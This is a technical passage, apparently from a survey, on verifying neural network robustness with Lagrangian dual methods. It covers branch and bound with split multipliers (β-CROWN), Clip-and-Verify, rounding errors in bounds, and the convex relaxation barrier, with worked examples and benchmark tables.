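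Even so, CAPM did well against verifiers based on bound propagation and related relaxations. In one comparison that Bai and colleagues highlight, it verified 98 per cent of the images, against 76 per cent for PRIMA, 73 for DeepPoly and 8 for DeepZ, and ran 40, 20 and 2 times as fast as those verifiers, respectively. The identity also holds for overlapping pooling windows. A network rewritten with it contains only entry-wise ReLUs, so both duality theorems apply, although the bound may be looser than the one from treating the windows jointly.

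### Attention layers and learned activations

Transformers combine GELU or Swish with attention layers, which use softmax and products of variables. For softmax, the dual can give tighter bounds than the separate envelopes, as described earlier, but the verifier has to solve an optimization problem over all the scores at once. Products are simpler because $z_1z_2 - m_1z_1 - m_2z_2$ is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so its maximum over a box is at one of the four corners. Evaluating it at those corners gives the exact offset for any pair of slopes.

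A product is non-interactive if it shares neither of its two inputs with another product. But attention multiplies the same entry by many others, so its products share inputs. The verifier can give each product its own copy of every shared entry and add affine equations that set the copies equal. The resulting layer is non-interactive, so Theorem 4.2 applies, but the relaxation may be looser.

The same issue arises in networks that learn their activation functions, such as Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs). Each connection in a KAN has its own learned curve, so several curves depend on the same input. If two of these curves are $\tanh x$ and $-\tanh x$ on $[-1, 1]$, their sum is always 0, but the relaxation allows a sum of up to 0.109 when each curve has its own copy of $x$.

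Closed forms can't be prepared in advance for KANs, because their activation functions are learned during training. In *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) assume only that a routine can bound an activation function's derivative on any interval. Such a bound also gives the Lipschitz constant that SLiR needs.

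Schwartz and colleagues replace each curve with straight pieces plus an error bound and pass the result to a mixed-integer solver, without using the dual themselves. They divide a fixed total number of pieces among the curves to minimize the error bound for the whole network. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which dynamic programming can solve. On KANs with 20 to 22,000 parameters, the method gave consistently narrower output ranges than spreading the pieces evenly, in roughly the same total time.

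### Exact verification with smooth activations

The slope-and-offset rule takes similar work for tanh and ReLU, but the two differ in exact verification. If a ReLU network with rational weights has a counterexample, it has one with rational coordinates short enough to check in polynomial time. This argument fails for tanh and sigmoid because they produce transcendental numbers. Bournez and colleagues note that exact verification for these activations involves constraints whose decidability depends on contested hypotheses.

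They therefore study a version with a tolerance $\delta$. The answer must be yes if some input brings the output within $\delta$ of the forbidden region, and no if every input keeps it more than $2\delta$ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. They show that this problem is NP-complete at width six for every continuous activation that is not a polynomial, has a non-zero slope at some point near which it is smooth, and is easy to compute together with its Lipschitz constants. Swish, ELU and softplus meet these conditions. Dvijotham and colleagues show that verification over a box of inputs is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer of sigmoids.

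Smoothness does help when the perturbation is small. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that for a network with one hidden layer and a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the nominal input, an iteration converges to the exact worst case if $\epsilon$ is below a limit that one can compute in advance. Each step moves to the point on the ball's surface in the direction of the current gradient. The limit depends on the size of the gradient at the nominal input and on how fast the gradient can change. For the running example with tanh, the limit is about 0.65. The theorem does not cover the ReLU, whose gradient jumps at zero.

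For larger perturbations, an exact verifier has to split the problem into cases. Splitting a ReLU at zero gives two linear functions, so no relaxation error remains in that neuron. Splitting tanh at zero on $[-2, 2]$ only reduces the greatest distance between its upper and lower bounds from 0.398 to 0.283, so the verifier may have to split the same neuron many times, and it has to choose where.

GenBaB, a verifier that Shi and colleagues published in 2025, extends branch and bound to such functions. According to Schwartz and colleagues, it optimises the splitting points in advance for a fixed library of functions, selects one of them during the search, and bounds each case with the α,β-CROWN verifier. They suggest that their own dynamic program could supply the splitting points for functions outside the library.

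No choice of splitting points guarantees an answer in every case. If the exact minimum margin of a tanh network is zero, finer splits can keep raising the lower bound toward zero without ever establishing whether the minimum is zero or slightly positive.

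## Which algorithms solve the dual, and how do they handle case splits?

An exact verifier that splits neurons may have to bound thousands of cases for a single image. It can compute each bound by solving either the relaxed problem or its dual, which have the same optimal value by strong duality. Verifiers rarely have time to solve either one fully, so the choice depends on what a solver can return when it stops early.

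Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, point out that most linear programming relaxations give a valid bound only if the solver reaches the optimum. In the running example, the input $(0, 0)$ with both outputs at 0 satisfies every relaxed constraint and has margin 2.5, but the relaxed minimum is $-0.5$. The dual simplex method gives valid bounds before it reaches the optimum because its intermediate points satisfy the dual's constraints, but its iterations are slow. When Bunel and colleagues stopped Gurobi, a commercial solver, at about the running time of their own method, its bounds became much worse and stopping early saved little time.

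A dual method needs only operations that run well on GPUs, and the verifier can evaluate several hundred cases in parallel. A linear programming solver is still the better choice when there are few problems to solve and the exact optimum matters. It also returns an input that minimizes the relaxed margin, and that input may be a real counterexample. A dual solver also produces candidate counterexamples, because each evaluation finds the worst input for the current multipliers.

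### Supergradient ascent

The dual function is concave but has kinks, where it has no gradient, so the solver uses a supergradient instead. This is the slope of a line (or plane) that touches the function at the current multipliers and is never below it. Finding it requires no extra computation. Once the solver has found the values that minimise the Lagrangian, the supergradient for each affine equation is the amount by which those values violate it, $z - Wx - b$.

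In the running example, both equations share the multiplier $m$. For $m$ between 0 and 0.5, the minimisation picks $z_1 = z_2 = 2$ and $x_1 = 1$, so the average violation is $2 - 1 = 1$ and $m$ should rise. For $m$ above 0.5, it picks $z_1 = z_2 = -2$ and the average violation is $-3$. Suppose the solver starts at $m = 0.05$ and always moves by 0.2 times the average violation:

| Step | $m$ | Lower bound $g(m)$ |
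|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | $-1.4$ |
| 1 | 0.25 | $-1.0$ |
| 2 | 0.45 | $-0.6$ |
| 3 | 0.65 | $-1.4$ |
| 4 | 0.05 | $-1.4$ |

The solver is back at its starting point, so it will repeat the cycle forever without reaching $-0.5$. It can keep the best bound so far, $-0.6$, but it has to shorten its steps to get closer. Bunel and colleagues combine a decreasing step size with Adam, a standard update rule for training neural networks.

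### Lagrangian decomposition

Bunel and colleagues change what the solver minimises at each step by giving every pre-activation two copies. The copy $z_A$ is the output of the affine map, and $z_B$ is the input to the activation. They move the constraint $z_A = z_B$ into the objective with a multiplier $\rho$, which splits the problem into one subproblem per layer. The first subproblem contains the input set and the first affine map, and each later one contains a relaxed activation layer and the affine map after it.

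Bunel and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks, setting $\rho = \mu$ gives a bound at least as high as the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues gives with the same $\mu$ and any activation multipliers $\lambda$. This follows from weak duality within one subproblem. Bunel and colleagues' decomposition keeps the link between a neuron's pre-activation and its output as a constraint, while the other dual replaces it with a penalty, which cannot give a higher minimum than the constraint.

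The two-layer network from the discussion of bound propagation shows how large the difference can be. It has $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $z_2 = x_1$, $v = y_1 - y_2 - 0.5$ and the margin $1.2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$. With the multipliers $0.25$ and $-0.25$ in the first layer and $0.5$ on the equation for $v$, the decomposition gives a bound of $-0.05$, which is the relaxed optimum. With the same $\mu$ and the first-layer $\lambda$ set to zero, Dvijotham and colleagues' dual gives $-1.3$. Setting $\lambda$ to $W^\top \mu = (0.5, -0.5)$ raises this bound to $-0.05$.

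For ReLU networks, the decomposition has the same dual function as the unconstrained dual of Salman and colleagues, which fixes $\lambda$ at $W^\top\mu$.

### The proximal solver and its timings

Supergradient steps overshoot because the minimising values jump. In the running example they jump from 2 to $-2$ as $m$ passes 0.5. The proximal solver of Bunel and colleagues dampens the jumps by adding a quadratic penalty on the difference between the copies,

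$$\frac{1}{2\eta}\,\|z_B - z_A\|^2,$$

and then moves $\rho$ by $(z_B - z_A)/\eta$. The penalty links neighbouring layers, so the inner problem no longer has a closed-form solution. The solver approximates it with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, one layer at a time. It replaces the objective with a linear approximation, minimises that by comparing corners as before, and moves part of the way toward the result. A formula gives the best length for this move, so nobody has to tune it. To get a valid bound, the solver then evaluates the original dual function, without the penalty, at its current $\rho$.

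Proximal steps are slower than supergradient steps, so 400 of them take as long as about 740 supergradient steps on the decomposition or 1,040 on Dvijotham and colleagues' older dual. The proximal solver still had the best bounds on average when all three methods ran for the same time on a CIFAR-10 network, and the older dual had the worst.

Bunel and colleagues also ran each solver inside branch and bound on three CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit per property. The table gives the average time and the share of properties that timed out.

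| Bounds for each case | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1,589 s (10.6%) | 2,912 s (50.7%) | 3,007 s (54.0%) |
| Dvijotham and colleagues' dual | 427 s (6.5%) | 1,049 s (20.0%) | 509 s (9.6%) |
| Decomposition, supergradient | 377 s (5.8%) | 920 s (18.0%) | 390 s (7.2%) |
| Decomposition, proximal | 369 s (5.8%) | 891 s (18.0%) | 385 s (6.8%) |

Most of the saving comes from replacing a solver on one CPU with a dual method that bounds 200 to 300 cases at once on a GPU. The better dual and the proximal steps together save a further 14 to 24 per cent.

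### Zonotopes in the inner problem

All these solvers minimise over a box of pre-activations, so they treat the neurons in a layer as independent. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan et al., 2022) replaces the box with a zonotope, which is the image of a box under an affine map and can represent correlations between neurons.

The zonotope is exact for the first layer of the running example. As $x_1$ and $x_2$ range over $[-1, 1]$, the pair $(z_1, z_2)$ fills the diamond $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$, which has half the area of the square $[-2, 2]^2$. The square's corner $(2, 2)$, which gave the bound of $-1.5$ at $m = 0$, lies outside the diamond. On the diamond, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ is at most 2, so the dual function at $m = 0$ is $2.5 - 2 = 0.5$, the exact minimum.

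This bound exceeds the relaxed minimum of $-0.5$ without contradiction, because the smaller domain makes it the dual of a different problem. But the inner minimisation no longer splits into one-variable problems. Minimising a combination of ReLUs over a zonotope amounts to verifying a network with one hidden layer, which Froese and colleagues proved coNP-hard. Jordan and colleagues therefore solve relaxations of these inner problems, and how much of the gain remains depends on how tight the relaxations are.

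### What a split adds to the dual

Branch and bound splits an unstable ReLU into a case with $z \ge 0$, where the output is $z$, and a case with $z \le 0$, where it is 0. In the running example, three final cases are enough:

| Case | Linear lower bound on the margin | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1 \le 0$ | $1.5 - 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | 0.5 |
| $z_1 \ge 0$ | $1.5 - 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$ | $-0.5$, so split again |
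| $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_2 \ge 0$ | $2.5 - 2x_1$ | 0.5 |
| $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_2 \le 0$ | $2.5 - x_1 - x_2$ | 0.5 |

The bound for the whole problem is the lowest bound among the remaining cases. It is $-0.5$ after one split, and after two it is 0.5, which is the exact minimum.

These bounds use the split only to replace a triangle with a straight line. They ignore the condition on $z$ itself, and here that does no harm, because the worst input in each final case already satisfies the conditions. In general it does. Take the margin $2.5 - y_1 + y_2$, for which bound propagation gives the exact minimum of 0.5 without any split. If we now assume $z_2 \ge 0$, then $y_2 = z_2$, and the backward pass gives

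$$2.5 - (0.5z_1 + 1) + z_2 = 1.5 + 0.5x_1 - 1.5x_2 \ge -0.5.$$

The split has made the bound worse. The minimum is at the input $(-1, 1)$, which is outside this case because $z_2 = -2$ there.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) solve this problem in *Beta-CROWN* by giving each split its own multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. When the backward pass reaches a split neuron, it subtracts $\beta z$ if the case assumes $z \ge 0$ and adds $\beta z$ if it assumes $z \le 0$. Within the case, this term is never positive, so the result remains a lower bound. In the example it becomes

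$$1.5 + (0.5 - \beta)\,x_1 - (1.5 - \beta)\,x_2 \;\ge\; 1.5 - |0.5 - \beta| - |1.5 - \beta|.$$

| $\beta$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | $-0.5$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $-0.5$ |

Any $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1.5 restores the bound of 0.5.

In the notation of the dual, $\mu = \lambda + \beta$ for a neuron that the split turns on and $\mu = -\beta$ for one that it turns off. Ordinary bound propagation fixes $\mu$ at $\lambda$ or 0, respectively. Adding $\beta$ lets $\mu$ vary, though less freely than in the general dual. Wang and colleagues prove that, with fixed pre-activation bounds, jointly optimizing the slopes $\alpha$ and multipliers $\beta$ gives the optimum of the linear program with the split constraints. The bound is concave in $\beta$ when the slopes are fixed.

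### How a rising bound discards an empty case

Some combinations of splits rule out every input. Suppose we add a third neuron with $z_3 = x_1 - 0.5$ to the running example and assume $z_1 \le 0$, $z_2 \le 0$ and $z_3 \ge 0$. Any two of these conditions can hold together, but all three cannot, because the first two add up to $2x_1 \le 0$ and the last requires $x_1 \ge 0.5$.

With multipliers $\beta$, $\beta$ and $2\beta$, the splits contribute

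$$\beta z_1 + \beta z_2 - 2\beta z_3 = 2\beta x_1 - 2\beta x_1 + \beta = \beta.$$

The inputs cancel, leaving a positive constant. If the bound without these terms is $-3$, adding them makes it $-3 + \beta$, which becomes positive once $\beta$ exceeds 3. The verifier then discards the case like any other verified case.

Without split multipliers, the bound stays at $-3$ however long the solver runs. Wang and colleagues note that branch and bound with plain CROWN is therefore incomplete and still needs a linear programming solver to find the empty cases. Branch and bound with $\beta$ and ReLU splits is complete, because once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, no relaxation is left and the best multipliers give the exact minimum of each case. Gradient steps only approach that minimum, so they settle a case with a positive minimum in finite time but may never settle one whose minimum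 is exactly zero.

### How much the split multipliers save

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on 100 properties for each of the base, wide and deep CIFAR-10 networks, again with a one-hour limit. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which neuron to split next. BaBSR uses a formula to estimate the effect of each split. FSB uses such estimates to pick a few top candidates, then computes bounds for the resulting cases before choosing one.

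| Bounds for each case | Splitting rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 2,871 s | 2,751 s |
| Lagrangian decomposition | FSB | 309 s | 166 s | 10.5 s |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s | 118 s | 6.1 s |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 s | 78 s | 5.7 s |

Xu and colleagues' verifier, which optimises slopes but has no split multipliers, averaged 695, 496 and 106 seconds. On the deep network it needed about 2,455 cases per property, compared with 205 for β-CROWN with the BaBSR rule. The times for the competing methods come from their own authors, so different hardware may explain part of the gap in time, but it does not affect the number of cases.

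A verifier can also stop the search early and return the lowest bound among the open cases. On one MNIST network trained to resist attacks, plain CROWN verified 1 per cent of 200 test images. With splits and multipliers, Wang and colleagues verified 70.5 per cent, taking about 21 seconds per image. No verifier could have exceeded 76.5 per cent, because the network misclassified the other 23.5 per cent or an attack found counterexamples for them.

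### Clip-and-Verify

A split can also narrow the pre-activation bounds of other neurons, which would tighten their triangles. β-CROWN can in principle capture this by running an optimised pass for every hidden neuron, each with its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) observe in *Clip-and-Verify* that this takes too much computation in practice, and that existing implementations compute the hidden bounds once at the start and do not update them.

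Their cheaper method reuses the linear bounds that the first pass produced. Each hidden neuron already has a linear bound in terms of the input, and a split turns such a bound into a linear constraint on the input, $g^\top x + h \le 0$. To improve the lower limit on another neuron, with linear bound $a^\top x + c$, the verifier then solves

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \; a^\top x + c \quad \text{subject to} \quad g^\top x + h \le 0.$$

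This problem may have thousands of variables, but its dual has a single multiplier. For a box of inputs with centre $\hat{x}$ and half-widths $\epsilon_j$, the dual function is

$$D(\beta) = (a + \beta g)^\top \hat{x} - \sum_j |a_j + \beta g_j|\,\epsilon_j + c + \beta h.$$

The dual objective is concave and piecewise linear in $\beta$, with kinks only where some $a_j + \beta g_j$ is zero. The solver sorts the kinks and picks the one where the slope changes from positive to negative. This gives the exact optimum in time proportional to $n \log n$ for $n$ inputs, without gradient steps.

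Zhou and colleagues work through a small network with $x_1 \in [-1, 2]$, $x_2 \in [-2, 1]$ and

$$z_1 = x_1 - 7x_2 + 6, \qquad z_2 = 5x_1 - x_2 - 7, \qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

They want to prove that the output is never negative. Without a split, $z_2$ can reach 5. Now assume $z_1 \le 0$. For an upper limit we maximise $z_2 - \beta z_1$ over the box and look for the lowest result:

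| $\beta$ | Upper limit on $z_2$ | Slope beyond this point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | $-22$ |
| 1/7 | 1.857 | $-1$ |
| 5 | $-3$ | 2 |

The slope changes sign at $\beta = 5$, so the best upper limit is $-3$. (The paper gives the first slope as $-24$, but only its sign matters.) The second neuron is therefore off throughout this case. Both ReLUs output 0, and so does the network, which proves the property here.

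Relaxed clipping, a variant that needs less computation, shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every input satisfying the constraint, then recomputes the limits on all the hidden neurons from it. In the example, the box shrinks to $x_1 \in [-1, 1]$ and $x_2 \in [5/7, 1]$. The limit on $z_2$ is then about $-2.71$, which also turns the second neuron off. Zhou and colleagues report an output bound of only $-2$ for this variant because they keep the lower line $y_1 \ge z_1$ for the first neuron, although the split already sets its output to 0. If that output is set to 0, relaxed clipping proves the case too.

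With several constraints, the solver optimises one multiplier at a time, so it can stop short of the optimum. In the empty case with three neurons, suppose the bound without split multipliers is the constant $-1$. Raising any one of the three multipliers from zero lowers the bound, but raising them together in the right proportions increases it without limit.

Zhou and colleagues compared this solver with general ones on a hard property of ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. PDLP is Google's first-order solver for very large linear programs.

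| Solver | Time per round | Mean error of the bound | Runs without a valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping on a GPU | 0.0028 s | 0.00085 | 0% |
| Gurobi, 1 iteration | 2.08 s | 0.401 | 0% |
| Gurobi, 10 iterations | 2.47 s | 0.0007 | 0% |
| Gurobi, to the end | 2.50 s | 0 | 0% |
| PDLP, 10 iterations | 4.21 s | below 0.0001 | 48% |

Gurobi spends most of its time on preparation, so stopping it early saves little. PDLP's failures are easier to avoid than the table suggests. Because the inputs lie in a box, any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound. A verifier could therefore evaluate $D$ at the multipliers PDLP had reached when it stopped, instead of relying on what the solver reports.

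Reducing the number of cases does not always reduce the running time. On a benchmark for neural controllers, clipping every selected neuron cut the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On the nn4sys benchmark, it halved the number of cases but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, while relaxed clipping lowered the time to 1,194 seconds. The extra work helps most on hard problems. For the largest of three drone and cart control tasks, only the full method finished within the three-day limit, taking 29 hours and about 1.5 billion cases.

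### Choosing a split, and comparing two runs of a network

The dual function is a sum of terms, one or more for each neuron, so it also helps to decide where to split. For an unstable ReLU with $\lambda > 0$, the constant in the upper line lowers the bound by $-\lambda\,\underline{z}\,\overline{z}/(\overline{z} - \underline{z})$. A split removes this constant. BaBSR scores each neuron by such changes in its own terms, using numbers that a backward pass has already computed. In the running example, this reduction is 1 for each neuron, so the neurons get equal scores.

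Fukuda and colleagues extend the rule to global robustness, which requires that if two inputs in a region differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in each entry, their outputs differ by at most $\delta$. A verifier for this property follows two runs of the network at once, with pre-activations $z$ and $\hat{z}$. Their tool, SABRE, splits on the sign of the difference $z - \hat{z}$ rather than the sign of $z$. It bounds each case with a linear program and uses the terms of the dual to choose the next difference to split.

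These splits never remove the relaxation completely. If $z - \hat{z} = 2$, the outputs differ by 2 when $z = 2$ and $\hat{z} = 0$, by 1 when $z = 1$ and $\hat{z} = -1$, and by 0 when both are negative. Knowing that $z - \hat{z} \ge 0$ gives only $0 \le y - \hat{y} \le z - \hat{z}$, so SABRE is incomplete even if it splits every difference.

It still solved more problems than ordinary splits did on four of five benchmarks. The table shows how many problems each method solved, excluding those that needed no split. The middle column gives results for an ordinary BaBSR-style rule that considers each run separately.

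| Benchmark | Splits on single neurons | Splits on differences |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 12 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 23 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 28 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 24 | 33 |

On CIFAR-10, which type of split solved more problems depended on $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 1/256$, splits on single neurons solved 16 problems and splits on differences solved 5, but at $3/256$ the counts were 4 and 8. On ACAS Xu, SABRE solved 67 problems when it used the dual to choose differences and 44 when it chose them at random.

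### The verification competition

Comparisons in papers often mix hardware and settings, a problem that the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) avoids. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, held in Lisbon. The organisers ran every tool on standard cloud hardware, using common file formats for networks and properties and parameters that the tools' developers supplied. In 2025, entrants had to choose their parameters before the final test sets became public, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

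α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised slopes with split multipliers, won in 2021 according to Wang and colleagues, with the highest total score. According to Zhou and colleagues, it won again in 2025, and it now includes Clip-and-Verify. Its success is good evidence for dual methods on GPUs, though the tool also contains attacks, cutting planes and much engineering, and a total score cannot separate their contributions.

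### Rounding

A dual solver can find its multipliers approximately and still give a valid bound. In the running example, $m = 0.4999$ gives a valid bound of $-0.5002$ instead of $-0.5$. However, the verifier must evaluate the dual function correctly at those multipliers, and ordinary floating-point arithmetic does not guarantee that.

Large multipliers make the problem worse. Suppose a split multiplier $\beta = 10^8$ adds $\beta$ to the constant term and the worst input subtracts it again, so that the bound is

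$$(\beta - 3) - \beta + 0.5 = -2.5.$$

Near $10^8$, standard 32-bit floating point can represent only multiples of 8, so it rounds $\beta - 3$ back to $\beta$ and the computed bound is $+0.5$. The verifier would then accept a case that may contain a counterexample. Multipliers grow this large when a case is empty or nearly empty, so a verifier should not accept a positive value at a huge $\beta$ without a check.

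One remedy is to round every operation in the direction that lowers the bound. Another is to search for multipliers in fast floating-point arithmetic and check the result once in exact arithmetic. Every floating-point multiplier is also an exact fraction, so a separate program can evaluate the dual function at the final multipliers without rounding. That program must check the pre-activation bounds in the same way, because each is a dual value with its own multipliers.

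Rounding can also introduce a small error into the equation $\lambda = W^\top\mu$. If the hidden activations have no limits, any such error makes the true dual value $-\infty$. Dvijotham and colleagues' dual limits the activations, so an error of $10^{-7}$ on an activation between 0 and 2 lowers the bound by at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$, and the checker can subtract that amount.

Even an exact check proves a statement about a network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds too, so the proof applies to it only if the bound on the margin is larger than the error that rounding can cause in its scores.

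## How far is the common optimum from the true answer?

No multipliers can raise the layer-wise bound for the running example above $-0.5$, although the true minimum is $0.5$. To find out how much such gaps matter in trained networks, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the optimal layer-wise relaxation exactly. They could prove only a little more this way than with a quick dual bound, and they named this limit the convex relaxation barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja and Anderson, 2020) presents a tighter relaxation to which the limit does not apply.

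### The methods compared

Salman and colleagues used only ReLU networks, so every relaxed problem was a linear program. They compared three ways of bounding the margin:

- LP-ALL solves two linear programs for each hidden neuron, one per pre-activation bound, and then one for each rival class.
- LP-LAST takes the hidden bounds from Wong and Kolter's backward pass and solves only the programs for the rival classes.
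- LP-GREEDY uses the backward pass for everything.

LP-ALL gives the common optimum of the primal and the dual. Without case splits, α-CROWN cannot exceed this optimum, because its hidden-layer bounds are never tighter than LP-ALL's.

To estimate the true answer, the study used an attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), and an exact solver. The solver treats verification as a mixed-integer linear program, in which each unstable neuron has a variable that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). It had an hour per problem and did not always finish. The whole study needed around 100 million linear programs, which took 22 CPU-years on a 1,000-node cluster, or about seven seconds of CPU time each.

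### Robust error on handwritten digits

The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which a counterexample exists. A verifier's upper bound on this error is the share of images that it fails to prove robust. The table gives the results for MNIST, in per cent, with $\epsilon$ as a fraction of the brightness range. "Dual bound" means that the network was trained to maximise Wong and Kolter's bound. All the networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons, except the one marked with an asterisk, which has a single hidden layer of 500.

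| Training | $\epsilon$ | Clean error | True robust error | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53 | 4.18 to 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 1.62 | 6.11 to 11.38 | 23.29 | 33.09 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| Adversarial* | 0.1 | 4.18 | 14.36 to 30.81 | 60.14 | 67.50 |
| Normal | 0.02 | 2.05 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
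| Normal | 0.03 | 2.05 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| Normal | 0.05 | 2.05 | 53.37 to 94.04 | 97.95 | 99.39 |
| Dual bound | 0.1 | 4.09 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| Dual bound | 0.2 | 15.72 | 36.33 | 37.50 | 41.67 |
| Dual bound | 0.3 | 39.22 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |
| Dual bound | 0.4 | 67.97 | 83.17 | 83.62 | 87.89 |

On the adversarially trained two-layer network at $\epsilon = 0.1$, the exact solver proved about 66 per cent of the images robust, while LP-ALL proved only 38 per cent. Replacing the greedy bound with the exact relaxed optimum lowered the certified error by about 10 points. This closed between 18 and 26 per cent of the gap between the greedy bound and the true error, and the rest of the gap comes from the relaxation itself.

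By contrast, on the networks trained with the dual bound, LP-ALL certifies nearly 97 per cent of the robust images at $\epsilon = 0.1$. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, it overstates the true error by only 0.32 percentage points, while LP-GREEDY overstates it by 7. A better dual solver could therefore remove most of LP-GREEDY's overstatement. But the $\epsilon = 0.3$ network misclassifies 39 per cent of the unperturbed digits, so Salman and colleagues see little practical use in the tighter bound.

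We can learn little about the relaxation gap from the normally trained network at $\epsilon = 0.05$, because the exact solver only narrowed the true answer to a range of 40 points.

### Certified radii

Their other experiment measured how large a perturbation each method could certify. For each image, a search over $\epsilon$ found the largest radius the verifier could prove safe and the smallest radius at which PGD found a counterexample. The true limit lies between the two. The table gives mean radii for some of the MNIST networks, in thousandths of the brightness range.

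| Network | Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Normal | 15.0 | 16.3 | 18.9 | 52.7 |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 73.4 | 77.1 | 85.9 | 155.2 |
| Small convolutional | Dual bound | 153.2 | 160.8 | 160.8 | 226.7 |
| 2 layers of 100 | Adversarial | 41.7 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 81.2 |
| 9 layers of 100 | Adversarial | 19.4 | 21.1 | 25.4 | 94.6 |

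For the normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the attack radii were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radii. For networks trained with the dual bound, the factor was below 1.5. Salman and colleagues give a range of 1.5 to 2 for CIFAR-10, although for three of the four normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, the mean attack radius is more than 2.3 times the mean certified radius.

These figures are less precise than the robust errors because they come from only ten images per data set. The sample was small because each step of the search with LP-ALL required solving programs for every neuron again. The searches for LP-LAST and LP-ALL also stopped at a resolution of 5 per cent of the greedy radius. In many rows, LP-LAST's mean radius is exactly 5 per cent above LP-GREEDY's, which is a single step and too small a difference for the experiment to measure accurately. Some of the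 distance to the attack radius may also be due to weakness in the attack. On the single-layer network in the robust-error experiment, PGD found an error of 11.51 per cent, while the exact solver showed that the error was at least 14.36 per cent.

### Where the looseness comes from

Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness: relaxing each activation over a box, compounding errors in the pre-activation bounds, and unstable neurons. Their tables help separate the first two.

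A box records the range of each neuron but not which values can occur together. In the running example, this lets each neuron's output be 0.5 too high at the relaxed optimum, which accounts for the whole relaxation gap of 1. A relaxation of both neurons together could use the fact that $y_1 + y_2$ never exceeds 2.

In the network with a single hidden layer, the pre-activations are affine functions of the input, so all three methods have exact bounds for them and no error can build up from earlier layers. LP-ALL still gives a robust error of 60.14 per cent, although the true figure is at most 30.81 per cent. At least 29 points of the certified error therefore come from relaxing each neuron in the layer separately.

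In deeper networks, compounding errors are the second source of the gap. Among the adversarially trained networks with 100 neurons per layer, LP-ALL's radius fell short of the attack's by a median of 33 per cent with two layers and 64 per cent with nine. LP-ALL solves for the hidden bounds exactly, while LP-LAST does not. Its mean certified radius was 20 per cent larger than LP-LAST's in the nine-layer network but no larger in the two-layer one. The nine-layer network also has more neurons, so depth may not explain the whole difference.

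The error can also grow with the number of unstable neurons. If we take $m$ copies of the running example, each with its own inputs, and add up their margins, the relaxation gap is $m$.

The relaxation is loose even without training. In networks with random weights, the mean attack radius was 1.9 to 4.5 times the radius LP-ALL certified. The rows for the dual bound suggest that training can change how loose the relaxation is.

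### Training a network to fit the bound

Salman and colleagues concede that the barrier need not be a problem for someone who can choose the network. Certified training computes the loss from a verifier's lower bounds on the margins instead of the margins themselves, so gradient descent pushes the weights toward values for which those bounds are high.

One way to achieve this in the running example is to add a bias of 2 to each neuron, so that $z_1 = x_1 + x_2 + 2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2 + 2$, and raise the constant in the margin from 2.5 to 6.5. Both pre-activations then range over $[0, 4]$, so both neurons are always on. The margin becomes $2.5 - 2x_1$, and the relaxed minimum equals the exact minimum of 0.5. The verifier can prove robustness at once, but the network is now linear on this box, and its margin no longer depends on $x_2$.

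Most current methods train with interval arithmetic, usually called interval bound propagation (IBP), although it gives the loosest bounds of all. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) describes a measure of this looseness, the ratio of the radius of the tightest possible output box to the radius that IBP computes. Without the ReLUs, the two neurons in the running example sum to $2x_1$, with radius 2. IBP ignores the cancellation of $x_2$ and gives radius 4, so the ratio is 0.5. According to the same paper, earlier work showed that this ratio falls with depth and width at initialisation, but rises under IBP training if the network is wide enough.

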